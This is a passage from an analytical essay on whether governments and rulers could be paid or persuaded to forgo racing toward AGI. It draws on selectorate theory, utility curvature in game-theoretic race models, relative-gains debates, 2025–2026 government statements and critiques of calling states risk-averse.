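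The Russian case is weaker still. Levin (2021) recounts in *The First Main Line in Russia* that all the ministers opposed a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow, but Tsar Nicholas I overruled them in 1842 and built it with state money. The finance minister, Egor Kankrin, had called a longer line "several centuries premature". Levin quotes mostly economic objections from him, including the cost of land and the forests that engines would burn for lack of coal. Kankrin may have had political fears that he kept to himself, but the tsar, who had the most power to lose, wanted the railway.

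Both governments tried to make railways safe for themselves. Early passengers from Vienna needed a police permit for each journey, and the architects of one Viennese station had to keep it low so that guns at the nearby arsenal could fire on the city centre during an uprising. Nicholas approved a line from Warsaw to the Austrian border for military reasons, and RailStaff, a railway magazine, reports that it was first used to carry troops to crush a revolt in Hungary. This suggests that a nervous government would be more likely to insist on controlling AGI than to give it up.

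### What wealth does for a ruler

Rulers who want above all to stay in power value national wealth mainly to the extent that it helps them do so. Selectorate theory, as presented in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with a say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can reward its members directly with money or privileges, but one who needs millions of supporters cannot afford to do that and has to offer public goods such as safety and sound economic policy.

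Suppose a dictator depends on 5,000 officers and officials, and $200,000 a year keeps each of them loyal. That comes to $1 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what it would cost to compensate a large country's whole population for giving up AGI. An elected government would have to show a benefit to tens of millions of people. Paying a dictator to give up AGI could therefore cost far less than paying a democracy to do so, although the dictator's subjects might get no compensation for their loss.

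However, the sum needed to keep a coalition loyal can change. Bueno de Mesquita explains in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded talk, that leaders must pay their supporters just enough that they would not do better by defecting to a rival. If AGI multiplied the state's revenue by ten, anyone plotting a coup could promise the coalition a share of the larger revenue, and the dictator would have to pay more to keep its loyalty. Making the state richer may therefore do little to keep the ruler in power, because the wealth would pass to whoever took over.

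How a government responds to the threat of revolution also depends on where its money comes from, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Governments with revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid, tend to restrict freedoms that help people organise. Governments that depend on their citizens' work tend to provide more public goods. AGI would be an extreme source of revenue without workers, which makes it attractive to a repressive ruler in a way that ordinary growth is not. A large foreign payment for restraint on AGI would also be revenue of this kind, and might also lead the government to restrict those freedoms.

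### AI that protects the ruler

Some AI already appears to make autocrats safer. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combine records of local unrest in China with police and other security agencies' contracts for facial-recognition systems. Their data cover 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*. Local agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest, and better cameras too.

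It is harder to know whether the systems worked, because officials bought them where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the weather, which affects how many people go out to protest. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition for security than in places that had bought less. AI bought for other public purposes made no such difference. This is good evidence that the systems had some effect, though Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate it directly, and they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

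The purchases also sped up AI development. Two years after winning their first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. A government that buys AI to control its citizens helps create an industry that would lose from restraint. Political institutions seem to affect how much the technology strengthens rulers. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, finds that it helps autocracies with digital repression but finds no effect in democracies.

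Public surveillance does little to protect a ruler from a military coup. Egorov and Sonin cite Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power between 1945 and 2002. AGI might deal with this threat too, by monitoring officers and running weapons and police forces that no longer depended on people's willingness to obey. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition would shrink, perhaps to a handful of people. A ruler who is only 30% secure would have a great deal to gain from this.

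The rest of the ruler's coalition would have good reason to fear AGI. Generals and party officials can demand a share of power because the ruler needs them, and automated forces would end that need. Some might press for restraint, and others might try to take over the AGI programme themselves. The ruler would also have to trust the engineers who build the system, who would have to be competent, and dictators fear competent subordinates. AGI would therefore serve the ruler only if it worked and stayed in the ruler's hands, which is less likely than it working.

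Existing surveillance tools may also reduce what a ruler gives up by forgoing AGI. If these tools raised an insecure ruler's chance of survival from 30% to 60%, the ruler would no longer accept the AGI gamble at even odds. An agreement that banned AGI but allowed facial recognition would be easier for autocrats to accept, but it would harm the people they watch.

### Ambitions beyond survival

All these figures assume that rulers want nothing more than to stay in power. Many want to spread an ideology, restore an empire or be remembered for centuries, and these wants have no obvious ceiling. Let V be the value of success to a ruler, as a multiple of the value of simply keeping office. If failure still means losing everything, the ruler should gamble when

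chance of success > present chance of survival / V

If success is worth as much as keeping office (V = 1), a ruler who is 90% secure will gamble only if the odds of success are above 90%. If success would also bring glory, making it worth three times as much as keeping office (V = 3), odds above 30% are enough. A ruler who is 30% secure and has no such ambitions would need the same odds. If V has no limit, the ruler could accept arbitrarily low odds.

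Payments are a poor substitute for glory. In Egorov and Sonin's model of oligarchy, holding office brings money and an "ego boost". Politicians can promise the money to others in return for support, but not the ego boost. The German bankers who offered to build the St Petersburg to Moscow railway seem to have understood this, since they told Nicholas it would be "an unforgettable monument to the present reign". Leaders can also win glory by making peace, but this does not always help them at home. Mikhail Gorbachev won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1990, and the following year he lost office and the Soviet Union dissolved.

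A longer life could be an even stronger temptation, because the number of years in power can keep growing after the probability of staying in power has neared its limit of 1. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care strongly about their own survival may want superintelligence to arrive in time to free them from ageing. Suppose a ruler of 75 has a 90% chance of ruling for ten more years, and success with AGI would mean another hundred. If every year in power is worth the same, the ruler should accept the gamble at any chance of success above 9%. With the mildly diminishing value of extra years that Bostrom assumes (a γ of 0.26), the threshold is still only 16%.

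The ruler's age makes a large difference. For a ruler of 55 with a 90% chance of another thirty years in power, the same calculations give 27% and 37%. A younger ruler also has more time to wait for AGI to become safer. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who put little weight on distant years of life might prefer to delay superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival could be dangerous. An offer that satisfies a ruler at 55 may therefore not be enough once that ruler is 80.

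## When a rival may get there first

The prices worked out so far mostly assume that a state keeps what it has if it stays out of the AGI gamble. That is a fair assumption if its rivals stay out too. If they carry on, the state may end up at the mercy of whoever wins, and the same caution that made it willing to give up the gamble for a low price becomes a reason to race.

### Stopping together

In Forethought's example of the United States and China, an even race leaves the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Forethought weighs this race against sharing what AGI produces, but how much a power gives up by holding back depends on how the race compares with the 10 units each holds today.

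With logarithmic utility the race is worth 100 units to each power, as before, so each would want ten times its present resources to stop. Together they hold only 20 units, so neither could pay the other enough. At γ = 2 the race is worth about 2 units, so each power would much rather keep its 10 and would need no payment to stop if the other also stopped.

| γ | Value of an even race (units) | Payment wanted for mutual restraint (units) |
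|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 1.25 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | none |
| 2 | 2.0 | none |
| 3 | 1.4 | none |

A state is indifferent when the value of 10 units equals the average value of 10,000 units and 1 unit:

10^(1−γ) = ½ × 10,000^(1−γ) + ½ × 1^(1−γ)

If y = 10^(1−γ), the break-even equation becomes y⁴ − 2y + 1 = 0, because 10,000 is the fourth power of 10. The solution y = 1 gives γ = 1, where the formula does not apply. Dividing out the factor y − 1 leaves y³ + y² + y = 1, whose only positive solution is about 0.544, so the break-even γ is about 1.26.

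The happiness surveys happen to give the same figure, while most of the British estimates are nearer 1.5. If those numbers apply to governments at all, a government could be on either side of the threshold.

The break-even depends much more on what the loser keeps than on the size of the prize. Even if the winner got unlimited resources, the break-even would rise only to 1.30. If the loser kept 5 units instead of 1, it would rise to about 2, because losing the race would be less frightening.

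The odds matter as well. Suppose both powers agree that one of them has a nine-in-ten chance of winning. At γ = 1.5, the leader values the race at about 84 units and the laggard values it at 1.2. The laggard would gladly stop, but the leader would need more than four times what the two own together. At γ = 2, the leader is almost indifferent between racing and stopping. With logarithmic utility, it would need nearly 4,000 units to stop. That is less than half of what AGI would produce, so this leader would accept an equal share of the winnings but would not give them up.

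Forethought also shows that a deal to share resources becomes harder to reach as the powers learn who is ahead. With logarithmic utility, the surplus left after giving each side the least it would accept is 9,800 units at even odds, but only 879 when one side has a 99% chance of winning. A deal on restraint also becomes harder to reach, because the least a leader would accept rises faster as its odds improve than it falls as they worsen. Two governments that are unsure who would win would therefore accept less, on average, than two that have found out.

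### Stopping alone

Suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A state that holds back is left with 1 unit. If it races, it has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1 unit. Any state that prefers more to less will therefore race, however quickly its returns diminish. At γ = 2, racing is worth about 2 units to the state, which is a fifth of what it has today but twice what it would have if it held back. In theory, one extra unit would be enough to compensate it for not racing, but a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could later take that unit away.

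A state would still be tempted to race if its rival had stopped. By racing alone, it could expect 10,000 units instead of 10, which is better at every value of γ. At γ = 2 the two powers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

Diminishing returns weaken this temptation if cheating is risky. Suppose a state that cheats either reaches AGI before its rival notices or gets caught and sets off an open, evenly matched race. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of escaping notice is above 38% at γ = 1.5, 80% at γ = 2, and 98% at γ = 3. A cautious state already has most of what it wants and would lose a great deal in an open race, so even mediocre inspections might deter it. A state with logarithmic utility prefers the open race to the status quo, so no inspection would deter it.

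The danger of the technology has a similar effect. Suppose a state that races alone risks a disaster as bad as defeat. At γ = 2, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to keep the state from breaking an agreement, while with logarithmic utility the chance would have to be 75%.

### Four worlds

Much recent writing on AGI races is about when the danger to everyone is large enough to get states out of this trap. Roussel and colleagues sort the answers into four strategic worlds according to C, which measures how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. In Preemption, both states race, and no other outcome is stable. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

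In the evenly matched, winner-takes-all contest described earlier, Preemption gives way to Trust at a C of about 1.6, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. The gap between these thresholds is wide because a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe so little when the other side races. If both states are pausing and one starts to race, it raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% and the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12%. If both are racing and one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the state still taking the risks will probably win.

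More uncertainty about the technology narrows the gap. Doubling that uncertainty in their formulas lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

Subversion occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time on equal terms, it pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. In Forethought's example, by contrast, the leader was harder to satisfy. The results differ because a leader that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still expect to win, whereas lasting restraint means giving up the prize.

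Roussel and colleagues choose their payoffs directly instead of deriving them from wealth, so γ does not appear in their formulas, but it affects the value of C. In Forethought's units, suppose a catastrophe would cut each state's wealth from 1 unit to 0.1. With logarithmic utility, that loss is a quarter as bad as rising from 1 unit to 10,000 is good, so C is 0.25 and both states race. At γ = 1.5, C is 2.2, and each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. At γ = 2, C is 9.0, just enough for each to pause even if the other does not. The catastrophe and the odds are the same in all three cases. Two analysts who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree completely about whether a moratorium is in a state's interest, because they have made different unstated assumptions about curvature.

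### When the danger drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. His states are explicitly risk-neutral, so they value money linearly. Each can deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. The leader pays the cost of deployment, I, and wins a prize, V, if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer the same ruin, D. When the winner takes everything,

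leader's payoff = πV − (1−π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1−π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state will deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the prize is $10 trillion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each side $100 trillion. The leader can expect to lose $13 trillion and the follower $20 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the suicide region. In this example it runs from $1.25 trillion to about $26 trillion. A worse disaster widens the region, which would extend to about $251 trillion if ruin cost ten times as much.

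Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first survives, so the prospect of retaliation gives it a reason to wait. In his AGI race, waiting does not protect a state from a rival's mistake.

Making Tan's states risk-averse would not change this much. Ruin leaves the leader and the follower in nearly the same position, so it cancels under almost any utility function, and what remains is a choice between winning and losing. His result depends instead on the assumption that somebody is going to deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let both states choose a slower and safer path, and danger matters again. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both bear a cost c if either has accelerated. If x is the chance that a state on the slow path still beats one that accelerates,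 both states accelerate whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Both states accelerate unless the shared cost is above 16. Above that, both going slowly is stable, but so is both accelerating, so each state has to trust the other to go slowly. Tan says Abraham and colleagues consider states deciding whether to start a race, while he considers states already in one.

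The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model enter linearly. If A rises to 1,000, the shared cost needed to prevent a race rises from 16 to 196, and it keeps rising with the prize. If A and B instead measured utility with a ceiling, the required cost would have a ceiling too. In a version where the states choose again each year, cooperation is easier if the slow path brings good returns along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year, because cheating would put years of those returns at risk.

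The results of other models also depend on what states fear. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It concludes that states face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises the risk of great-power war and loss of control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which cooperation brings the most growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate.

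Tan also finds that if a state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a larger D makes it more eager to go first. Diminishing returns to wealth do little to weaken this result. In the example above, a state that thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Paying the state would not address that motive, but evidence that the rival had stopped or become more careful might.

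One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With his linear values and the original numbers, the follower would need about 49% of it for both states to wait as long as a planner who cared about both would want. Sharing is far more effective when returns to wealth diminish. Suppose the winner must leave the loser 100 of the 10,000 units in Forethought's example. At γ = 2, this 1% share removes 99% of the advantage of coming first. With logarithmic utility it removes about half, and with linear utility only 2%. A cautious state mostly wants to avoid ending up with nothing, and a small guaranteed share is enough for that, provided the winner can't take it back.

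### How bad it is to lose

All these results depend on how much a state would lose if a rival got AGI first, and there are good reasons to doubt that one state would dominate the rest. *Against racing to AGI* argues that domination may need a very large lead. If AI improves in many small steps, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such leads are hard to keep, because a rival can steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. Military strength also depends on building large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

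The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical still in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could then not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

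If this is right, a state loses much less by stopping alone, because it keeps its 10 units when its rival wins and loses only its relative position. But the two sides would no longer stop together without compensation, since the fear of defeat was what made them willing to. At γ = 2, an even race in which the loser keeps all 10 units and the winner gets 10,000 is worth about 20 units, so each side would want to double its resources before it stopped. Each would want less if winning without domination also brought less. If the winner only doubled its 10 units, each side would want another 3.3.

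*Against racing to AGI* argues from tables that only rank the outcomes, so curvature plays no part. In the usual account, racing alone scores 4, holding back together 3, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower racing together to 1 because of the added danger, and racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but in their final table racing is still never worse than holding back, since it scores the same if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This is plausible, since a rival might be racing mainly out of fear, but the table doesn't show how governments would react.

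In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI. If leaders wrongly think a rival is close to being able to disarm them, they have the same reason to race, or to attack first, as they would if they were right.

### Whether rank has a ceiling

In Forethought's example each state cares only about its own resources. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued at length about whether states also mind how much others gain. Joseph Grieco held in 1988 that they do, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He wrote a state's utility as

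U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap. With a high k, a state will turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its partner more.

In an even race, neither side gains more than the other on average, so the average gap is zero and k drops out. Each state therefore values the race at about 4,990 units more than the status quo, however much it minds the gap. If a state stands aside while its rival wins, it loses 9 units plus 9,999 times k. A concern for relative gains in Grieco's form therefore doesn't change what a state gives up through mutual restraint, but it greatly increases what the state loses through unilateral restraint.

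Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care about little else. With more states, falling slightly behind one partner matters less, and a state that refuses to cooperate may fall behind all those that do. The race to AGI is closer to the two-state case that worried Grieco, since the United States and China are well ahead of the rest. But if both stopped, each would have to worry about other countries catching up.

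Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that states care about relative gains when a rival could use its gains to attack successfully, and need not care about them for their own sake. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, they can let others gain more. On this view, the dispute between Fearon and those who expect a decisive strategic advantage is also about how much relative position matters. A government that came to agree with Fearon might mind a rival's lead less.

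Relative position, unlike wealth, has a ceiling, because no state can hold more than 100% of world power or rank higher than first. In Forethought's example, two powers each have half of their combined total, and an even race gives each an equal chance of ending up with nearly all of it or nearly none. A state that values its share linearly is indifferent between the race and the status quo, so the slightest added risk of disaster makes it prefer the status quo. This holds whether the winner gets 10,000 units or a trillion, because its share is close to 100% either way.

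One state can gain relative power only at another's expense. A state with a 70% chance of winning the race will want 70% of the total. A 70–30 split would give both sides the same expected share as racing, and would be better than racing if the race were dangerous. But if the two start out equal, the state less likely to win would have to give up two-fifths of what it has now. The value of a share also may not rise steadily with its size. As on Fiammenghi's security curve, the last gains before dominance may be worth far more than the gains just before them.

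The problem is different when states care about rank. A leader that wants only to be first should welcome a halt that freezes everyone's position, since it would stay first without risk. The second-place power would gain nothing from the same halt and would prefer even a small chance of overtaking the leader. So the leader may be satiable while its rival is not, and the rival would need something else it values as compensation.

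### What governments say they want

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In a passage quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, President Trump lists the possible effects of breakthroughs, putting the global balance of power before new industries and changes in how people live. In February 2026 the American delegation to a summit in India rejected global governance of AI and offered to help allies build their own AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*.

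Trump was blunter after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts (2026)* reports that he refused to put "brakes" on AI and said the United States was leading China by a lot, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The two leaders did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

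On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The accord covers the danger of losing control of AI, which would harm everyone, but contains no commitment to hold back.

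China's plans also mix the two kinds of aim. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about use and aims to spread AI agents and smart devices through more than 90% of the economy and society by 2030. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control at the September 2026 summit, while Trump resisted curbs.

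On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in a statement that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to seek an international agreement on human oversight when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

| Statement | Absolute aims | Relative aims |
|---|---|---|
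| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | New industries, changes in how people live | Winning the race, the balance of power |
| Trump, September 2026 | Continued progress, protecting American companies | Keeping the lead over China |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None stated in its commitments |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | An industry worth 1 trillion yuan | Becoming the world's main centre of innovation |
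| China's AI Plus plan, 2025 | Widespread use across the economy | Little emphasis |
| Xi, September 2026 | Human control | None stated |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Human control | None stated |

Public statements are weak evidence of what governments would accept in a private negotiation, and they tend to suit the speaker's position. A country that is behind gains from rules that slow the country ahead, so Xi's call for safeguards would make sense whether he feared losing control of AI or wanted time to catch up. Britain has little chance of winning a race against the two largest powers, so it gives up less than they would by asking for limits. Governments that talk of winning may be addressing voters, or companies that want light regulation.

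Trump objected to slowing down and to sharing technology, and said that the United States would keep its lead. It is unclear whether his relative aim is only to keep that lead or to widen it. A halt that he trusted to stop China as well would preserve the lead without any payment. But if he wants the lead to keep growing, a halt would prevent that, however much money came with it.

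## Whether states can be called risk-averse at all

The argument for a finite price assumes that a government, like the shopkeeper, has a settled attitude to risk. The political scientist Barry O'Neill objects in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998) that "risk-averse" has no definite meaning for most of what governments pursue. His objection concerns the meaning of the term, so more data about governments would not answer it.

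Calling someone risk-averse means comparing their choices with those of a risk-neutral person, whom economists define as indifferent between a gamble and its average payout, such as a coin flip for $200 and a sure $100. This definition works for money because money comes in equal units. Adding a dollar to $2 is the same operation as adding a dollar to $5, so it makes sense to average sums of money and to ask whether each extra dollar adds less value than the last. IQ scores are different because nobody can say in what sense the step from 60 to 70 equals the step from 130 to 140. A government deciding whether to join an alliance or sign a treaty usually has several aims, and there is no common unit for averaging the possible results.

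Even when a good has units, one decision may allow several. In O'Neill's example, a person has $10,000 to invest for ten years and will then spend the proceeds on a holiday. One investment pays a known rate of interest. The other pays a rate that the investor will learn only after committing the money. The investor values an interest rate i at i^(3/2), which rises faster and faster as i increases, so in terms of interest rates the investor seeks risk. But a rate of i turns $10,000 into $10,000 × (1+i)^10. If w is the final sum divided by $10,000, the same values become

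u(w) = (w^(1/10) − 1)^(3/2)

This function is concave, so in terms of money the investor is risk-averse. (It is concave only at interest rates above about 5.9%, a condition O'Neill leaves out.)

Suppose the uncertain investment is equally likely to pay 6% or 14%, and the investor values it as much as a sure 10.4%. That is above the average rate of 10%, so the investor seems risk-seeking. In dollars, though, a sure 10.4% produces about $26,900, while the uncertain investment pays about $27,500 on average. The investor would rather have that average sum for certain, which is risk-averse. O'Neill argues that counting in money doesn't settle the matter, even if money seems to be what the investor really wants, because it is only a step towards the holiday, and counting in days of holiday could reverse the label again.

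Forethought's example of the United States and China has the same ambiguity. If both countries have logarithmic utility, they are risk-averse about the amount of resources they control but risk-neutral about its order of magnitude.

Changing the units doesn't change the price of restraint. The uncertain investment is worth $26,900 to this investor in any units, because its worth depends only on which gambles the investor would accept. Changing the units also doesn't remove the ceiling on utility that keeps the price of an unlimited prize finite, since if no sum of money is worth more than some maximum, no interest rate is either. We can also describe a ceiling without units. If a government's utility is bounded, some chance of disaster is too high for any prize to justify, whereas if its utility is unbounded and disaster is only finitely bad, a big enough prize justifies any chance of disaster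 short of certainty.

### Which aims have units

Income has units, so γ has a clear meaning for wealth. A probability of survival also has units, because a rise from 60% to 70% saves the state in as many cases as a rise from 80% to 90%. But a state that wants only to survive values every percentage point equally, so its utility has no curvature to measure. The same is true of a ruler who wants only to stay in office.

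In James Fearon's 1995 model of war, states fight over territory, which can be measured in square kilometres. O'Neill accepts that the model is sound on this point, but asks what its conclusions about risk mean for disputes over anything else.

Only some measures of relative position have units. A share of world output does. A share of military power, the measure on Fiammenghi's security curve, has units only after someone decides how many tanks equal a submarine. A different answer would stretch some parts of the curve and compress others, though it would still rise, fall and rise again. Rank, influence and status can only be put in order. First place is better than second and second is better than third, but there is no basis for treating the two steps as equal, so the claim that states have diminishing returns to influence has no definite meaning. Bostrom and colleagues avoided this problem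 by measuring power as the number of lives a person controls, but foreign ministries do not seek influence in any such unit.

### Definitions that do without units

O'Neill wants to keep the idea of an attitude to risk, and proposes two ways to define it without units. One is to compare choosers with each other. Suppose two governments each face a choice between peace and a war they could win or lose. One would fight if its chance of victory were at least 40%, while the other would fight only if its chance were at least 70%. The second government is more risk-averse. In the formal version, O'Neill plots one government's utility for each outcome against the other's, and the shape of the curve shows which is more risk-averse.

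This definition supports only comparisons. Britain and France may have been more willing to take risks than the United States when they intervened at Suez in 1956, but that doesn't mean they sought risk in an absolute sense. Psychologists already compare people this way. They ask, for example, how likely success would have to be before someone should give up medicine for a career in music. O'Neill reports that the answers correlate with traits such as impulsiveness and age. A person's answers are fairly consistent within one type of danger, but people who are bold with money may be timid about physical harm.

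O'Neill's other definition looks at how two goods combine. Suppose you can flip a coin for a sports car and a speedboat together, with nothing if you lose, or flip a coin to decide which one of them you get. Either way you have a one-in-two chance of the car and a one-in-two chance of the boat, so it doesn't matter which you like better. Someone who would rather be sure of getting one of them is risk-averse, and someone who prefers all or nothing is risk-seeking. For the risk-averse person,

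u(nothing) + u(both) < u(car) + u(boat)

Mathematicians call this property submodularity. It means the car adds less to your happiness if you already have the boat. To apply it, we only need to know that having both is more than having one.

For a government, the goods might be wealth and security. The AGI gamble resembles the all-or-nothing flip, since success might bring both and failure neither. But a government may prefer all or nothing only because each good is worth more when it has the other. Suppose that being safe and poor is worth 1, being safe and rich is worth 1.5, and riches are worth nothing to a conquered state. A coin flip for both or neither is then worth 0.75, while a flip for one or the other is worth 0.5. This government counts as risk-seeking however quickly its returns to wealth diminish. O'Neill notes that everyone would look risk-seeking about left and right shoes,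 and advises choosing goods that do not obviously complement each other, a condition that wealth and security may not meet.

O'Neill combines this definition with a theory by the psychologist Duncan Luce about how people value things they receive together. For two gains x and y,

u(both) = u(x) + u(y) − u(x) × u(y) / C

where C is a positive constant. If C is 10 and each gain is worth 6 by itself, the two together are worth 8.4. However many gains a person collects, their combined value never passes C. Utility can therefore have a ceiling even for goods without natural units. The experiments behind the theory are few, and their subjects were individuals, so they show that such a ceiling is possible but not that governments have one.

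### Reading attitudes from alliances

Some political scientists have tried to measure states' attitudes to risk from their behaviour. In *The War Trap Revisited*, Bueno de Mesquita (1985) revised an earlier theory of war by letting each state's utility function be concave or convex. He used states' military alliances to infer what they wanted. The online essay *War – What is it Good For?* explains that this method assumes countries ally with those they agree with, so two countries with entirely different allies probably disagree about much else.

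Bueno de Mesquita calculates the danger of each position a state could take by adding up what every other state could expect to gain by attacking it. He then places the state's actual position on a scale from the safest to the most dangerous, and counts a state near the safe end as risk-averse.

O'Neill points out that a state may be near the safe end just because the policy it prefers for other reasons happens to be safe. The alliance data are also doubtful. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) argues that alliances don't clearly show how similar two states' foreign policies are, because states sign them for many different reasons. According to *Comparing measures of political similarity*, Signorino and Ritter found logical flaws in the statistic researchers commonly used to compare alliances, and their replacement can give quite different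 results.

Another problem with Bueno de Mesquita's original theory was that whether a leader counted as risk-averse depended on how the outcomes were divided. The theory placed defeat, peace and victory at equal distances along a line and called a leader risk-averse if the value of peace lay above the midpoint between the values of the other two. If defeat is worth 0, peace 0.6 and victory 1, the leader is risk-averse. But suppose we split defeat into losing badly, losing, and losing narrowly, all worth about 0, and space the five outcomes equally. Peace is now three-quarters of the way along the line, where a risk-neutral leader would value it at 0.75. The same leader still values it at 0.6, and so now counts as risk-seeking.

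Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, applied Bueno de Mesquita's alliance-based measure of risk attitudes to countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992, and compared it with ratings of how democratic each country was. Democracies were more risk-averse, whatever their strategic situation. Countries moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than countries with stable governments of either kind, and the separate components of democracy had different effects. The result fits the earlier evidence that insecure rulers gamble, but it depends on the accuracy of the alliance measure. At most, the measure ranks states by their attitude to risk, which is all O'Neill's comparative definition would allow.

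In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) used a statistical model to estimate what made great powers start militarised disputes with rival great powers between 1816 and 1975. They found that the effect of uncertainty in the international system depended on the decision makers' attitude to risk. Arms races and shifts in power also mattered, while nuclear weapons seemed to have no systematic effect.

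The description of their data, *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (1995), lists nine great powers and explains that the measure of risk attitudes is based on findings from psychology. O'Neill objects that the researchers count a state as risk-averse if it avoids choices with unclear probabilities. That is usually called ambiguity aversion, and a person can dislike unclear odds yet enjoy a gamble whose odds are known. Nobody knows the odds of the AGI gamble. A government might refuse it for that reason alone, then accept it once its advisers gave a confident estimate of the odds.

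### States that see themselves falling behind

The psychological findings come from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so people tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. They also misjudge how much weight to give probabilities, which can strengthen or weaken this pattern.

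Suppose a country's national income is 100, and its leaders can keep that or take a coin flip between 140 and 60. Suppose also that they value a gain at its square root and a loss at minus twice its square root. If they measure gains and losses from today's 100, the coin flip offers an equal chance of gaining or losing 40, so they refuse it and would give up as much as 2.5 to avoid it.

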